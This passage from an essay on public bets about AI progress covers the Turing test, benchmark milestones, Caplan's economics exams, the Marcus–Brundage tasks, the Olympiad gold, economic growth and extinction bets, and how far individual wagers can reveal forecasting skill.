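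Forecasts on Metaculus are also hard to reconcile with each other. Metaculus (2022) has a separate question on when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, in which the judges do their best to identify the machine and the human foils to prove they are human. The median answer in October 2025 was May 10, 2029, which implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of that year. That test may be harder than the bet's, whose rules don't require informed judges. The 175 people who answered may also be more cautious than the 525 who answered Barnett's question.

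For the bet as written, the lower figures are easier to defend. Even if a machine indistinguishable from a person were certain to exist by 2029 and to take part in one session of three trials, its chance of success would range from 18% to 92%, depending on how many of the trials it must pass. If the three readings of the rules are equally plausible, Kurzweil's chance in that case is about 56%. Further sessions would raise this, and so would a machine that judges find more human than the foils, as they found GPT-4.5. A dispute over the rules, or a final session for which nobody has properly prepared a machine, would favor Kapor.

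## Other public wagers on AI and how they were settled

Another early Long Bets wager on automation is due at about the same time as Kapor and Kurzweil's. Craig Mundie of Microsoft predicted that commercial passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, bet against it. Schmidt will very probably win. On Metaculus' *By 2030, will commercial passengers routinely fly in pilotless planes?* (2020), 87 people put the chance at 2.5%. A few demonstration flights would also not be enough for Mundie to win, because the flights must be routine.

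In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood bet John Carmack, best known for writing video games, $10,000 for charity. Carmack wins if fully autonomous cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. The cars must meet Level 5 on the scale of the engineering society SAE, which means they can drive under all conditions. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they are only Level 4 because they keep to set areas, so Carmack could lose even if they were running in every major city.

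### Seven milestones and an early concession

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two researchers thought this was much too high: Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who had put the Kapor–Kurzweil bet on Metaculus. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 on slower progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a person.) They would win if no more than one of these things happened:

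- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- a laboratory trains one model with more than 10^30 operations, or on $1 billion worth of computing
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
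- a robot reliably handles the dishes at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500, with a deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the same list, with a deadline four years later. At those odds, the bet was worth taking for Helm-Burger if he was more than 75% sure of winning, and for Barnett and Besiroglu if they thought their chance was above 25%. Barnett said he expected to lose the longer bet but took it because the odds were good.

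Some readers objected that the offer did not contradict the original claim. They argued that someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept an even bet on the milestones unless they think the milestones are more than 50% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should expect AI to reach them easily. That is fair, but it also means AI could pass all seven without AGI being close, so the bet was a weak test of the disagreement that prompted it.

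After a language model made a large advance on MATH, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software to solve. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. He found similar mistakes in the rest of the list, and only the dishwashing robot still looked like a good bet. Computing for the largest models had been doubling every six months, and that trend alone would reach the billion-dollar milestone. Programs could pass the tests in APPS without being correct, and many people drive more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

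Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded in December. Barnett did not think he had lost yet. OpenAI's GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects. He thought he could now win only on a technicality, and he preferred to pay. AI has since passed the mathematics and benchmark milestones, so he would have lost anyway.

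One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against, but he did not. His median date for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, though he still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay it.

### Exams marked by the other bettor

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on fast progress. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT a labor economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) argued that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. He bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on five of his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029.

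Barnett chooses the AI, which takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. If Barnett thinks an exam or grade is unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one but cannot change the grade. If Tabarrok replaces more than four exams, the bet is cancelled. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. If he wins, Caplan "owes" him $500. The terms don't make clear whether this is in addition to returning his prepayment, but presumably it is, since otherwise Barnett would only get his own money back.

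Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected that AI might get an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam is an independent coin toss between the two grades, the chance of at least five As in six is 7/64, or 11%, which would have given Caplan about an 89% chance of winning. After seeing one exam, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%. If exams are again independent, that implies the AI would get an A nearly nine times out of ten.

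Caplan did not concede, and the bet formally runs until 2029. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had graded the exam separately and was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet. Caplan also wondered whether his blog post about the exam was in the training data. A new exam from fall 2023 made that unlikely. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on it, and 50 was enough for an A, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

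Caplan has twice given high marks that hurt his own side, which is a good reason to trust him as a judge. But the choice of examiner matters even when everyone is honest. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a University of Rochester economist gave the same model, GPT-4, questions from a second-year course, and it scored four out of 90.

### Marcus's lists of tasks

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029:

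- watch a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

Musk would win if AI managed three. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others raised the offer to $500,000, and Kelly offered to host the bet for the Long Now Foundation. In *Fortune*, Marcus (2022) and Wadhwa then accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI had to go. Musk never took the bet.

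He may have passed up a good bet. Metaculus users have put the chance that AI will do more than two of the five before 2030 at 96%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. But in June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. He called this a clarification, and it fits the idea of general intelligence. Still, an opponent who had accepted the 2022 text could have objected that it made the test harder.

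That same year, Marcus offered Musk another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, challenging Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. To win, Marcus needed only one intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI could not. Musk's staff did not answer when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the bet, and Marcus admitted in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he would have refused it too. We therefore can't infer from Musk's silence how confident he was.

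Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. On December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Marcus agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They kept the film, novel, code and proof tasks, dropped cooking so that the result would not depend on robots, and added obituaries, legal briefs and unfamiliar video games. They also added three much harder tasks, which require AI to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails all three of these, even if it does the other seven.

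Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, which makes sense only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. Anyone less sure than that would prefer Marcus's side, even if they think Brundage will probably win. The bettors later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. An early Metaculus forecast by 54 people put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%. Both men will donate their stakes whatever the outcome, and the winner will choose the charities.

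A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. It can count a task as done even if no system has attempted it, provided that AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This avoids the problem in the Kapor–Kurzweil rules, under which Kapor wins if nobody enters a machine, but the panel may have to guess what an unbuilt system could do. The mathematician Daniel Litt also found problems with the proof task. The revised version requires success on all 20 papers. It also limits how many pages of other literature the AI must read to follow them, but the limit is listed as "TBA".

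### A gold medal at the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, recorded probabilities instead of staking money. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance that AI would win gold at a Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano calculated that an observer who had trusted them equally might give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that outcome twice the probability. If AI did not win gold, the observer might give Christiano only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano soon added that neither of them had studied the question carefully enough to justify such a large update.

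In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president confirming Google's score. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had left the deadline ambiguous. Christiano meant an AI built before the 2025 contest, but Yudkowsky had written about a capability existing by the end of that year. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained in advance how he would judge the result. The system had to keep to the contestants' time limits, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. The July results satisfied both readings of the deadline, and by Christiano's criteria Yudkowsky won.

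The challenge on which Yudkowsky and Christiano based their forecasts required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Google and OpenAI had not released their systems, so under that rule their two gold medals would not have counted and the outcome would have been reversed. Yudkowsky rejected the requirement as a foolish obstacle, and Christiano's criteria do not include it. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet against Michael Vassar that also dropped the requirement and named an adjudicator in advance.

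Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that earlier systems could already solve problems about as hard as most of those in the contest. Both AIs solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was far harder. They could both have missed the medal if the first five had included another hard problem. Christiano had separately given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither AI solved it.

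### Official figures and the end of the world

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against them. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%.

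Official government figures decide the bet. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not be enough. If statisticians ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. If the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions will not reopen the bet. Nobody has put money aside, and the bettors have yet to choose an arbiter in case the figures are no longer published.

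Caplan has a similar bet with Holden Karnofsky, who wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. If neither happens, Caplan wins $1,000. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the test as whether such a change is "plausible — according to Bryan Caplan". This allows for errors in official statistics but makes Caplan, one of the bettors, the judge for two decades.

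Nobody can collect on a bet if AI kills everyone, so in bets on extinction the sceptic pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity survives. Caplan made such a bet in 2017 that would double his money in 12 years. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a 2026 version that would double it in less than four. These bets are equivalent to lending the pessimist money at about 6% and at least 19% a year. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate has little reason to accept, so a refusal may reflect interest rates more than doubts about extinction.

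The table compares the main wagers. The "AI side" expects faster or more dramatic change, and its break-even chance is the lowest probability of winning at which its bet makes sense.

| Wager, AI side first | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even chance | Who or what decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | January 1, 2026 | $500 v. $500 | 50% | Published results | Conceded in 2023 |
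| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | January 1, 2030 | $1,500 v. $500 | 75% | Published results | Conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett v. Caplan | January 30, 2029 | $500 v. $500 | 50% | Caplan, with an appeal | Not conceded in 2023 |
| Brundage v. Marcus | End of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000 | 91% | Agreed panel | Open |
| Yudkowsky v. Christiano | 2025 | None | Does not apply | Olympiad scores | Gold in July 2025 |
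| MacAskill and others v. Moll and Ho | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% | Official statistics | Open |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 17% | Caplan | Open |

Published scores leave the least room for argument, but as Barnett found, a score can measure something much easier than the bettors had in mind. Judges can correct for that if both sides trust them. A test that someone must organize may never be held, though this risk is small for Caplan's exams, which take far less work than the Kapor–Kurzweil interviews. A concession avoids these problems, but it requires a loser who cares more about the question than about winning on a technicality.

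### How little one bet reveals

A bet at even odds shows only that each side thought itself more than 50% likely to be right, and the winner receives the same amount however confident the two sides were. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a "yes" as 1. If one bettor gave an event a 90% chance, the other gave it 10%, and it happened, the errors are (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so the winner was a far better forecaster on this question. If the two had said 55% and 45%, the errors would be about 0.20 and 0.30, a small difference.

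Christiano's method gives a rough idea of how many bets it would take to tell forecasters apart. If two bettors put an event at 90% and 10%, the winner gave the actual outcome nine times the probability that the loser did. At 55% and 45%, the winner gave it only 1.2 times the probability, so the same person would have to win 11 such bets in a row to provide as much evidence as one result at 90% and 10%. Forecasters are easier to compare when they state probabilities on many questions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten forecasts about AI, five at about 80% and five at about 20%, which were scored publicly in August.

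A long winning record is also less impressive if the bettor chooses the questions. Over nearly two decades, Caplan had won every public bet that had ended, often by betting against dramatic change. A reader of *AI Bet!* pointed out that someone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95% of the time, by Caplan's estimate, but will be wrong about every one that transforms the world.

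The bets people remember are also a biased sample because they leave out people who declined to bet, such as Musk and the many LessWrong readers who expected AGI soon but did not take Barnett's offer. Timing adds to the bias. MacAskill can win as soon as one quarter's figures show enough growth, but Moll has to wait until early 2034. Most bets on whether AI will do something by a certain date work this way, so the bets that end early are mostly won by people who expected fast progress, even if those people lose most of the bets that run to the deadline.

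In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus Abramovitch bet $25,000 against $5,000 that the AI market would not crash by the end of 2026. He asked for payment months early because AI companies' revenues had already passed the levels named in the bet.
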